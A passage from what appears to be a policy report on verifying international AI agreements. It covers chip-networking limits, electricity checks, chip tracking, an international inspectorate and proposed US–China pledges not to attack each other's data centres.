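| Re-running parts of a training run to check the owner's account | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

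Limits on the network connections between chips would suit states that want to protect AI services without enabling a secret training run. Inspectors might check that chips are arranged in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones between groups. A group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

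Inspectors can also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. If 100,000 chips and their cooling should draw 140 megawatts but the meter shows 200, the owner would need to explain the difference. The check works less well at sites that mix old and new chips or run ordinary cloud services.

Inspections of declared sites would miss a hidden one. A state might also train a model across many small data centres, so inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, since few companies make them. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and would let only states that accept its safeguards import the most advanced chips. This would give importers a reason to join, but would put less pressure on a country that can make its own chips.

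*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Only the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because a state may pressure its workers to stay silent. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

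An inspector with access to a site's computers could steal the company's methods or learn how to damage the site, so monitoring at the gate is safer. Close inspection would be especially hard at an SL5 site, because its rules keep out nearly everyone. The owner might accept foreign cameras at the fence but would refuse a foreign device on its network.

### Agreements not to attack

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. India and Pakistan made a narrower promise in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several armed clashes.

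A similar list of data centres would reveal little about the largest ones, which satellites can already see. Agreeing on which sites to protect would be harder. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilian data centres, so a new agreement would add most by covering peacetime sabotage or sites with some military use. Governments would be reluctant to promise not to attack a building that runs an enemy's weapons. If the promise covered every AI site, each state would also have to trust that its rivals had no dangerous project under way at any of them, which is why Mazarr pairs such a promise with better intelligence.

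Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will accept inspections without pressure, and think the threat of sabotage could provide that pressure. But the threat could just as easily make a government hide its projects. An offer of access to chips, or a mutual promise not to attack, would give the government a reason to cooperate without that risk.

The United States and China have agreed on much less. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. The two countries held further talks on AI in 2026. Neither appears to have publicly promised to refrain from interfering with the other's data centres or to let the other's inspectors monitor the entrances to its own.
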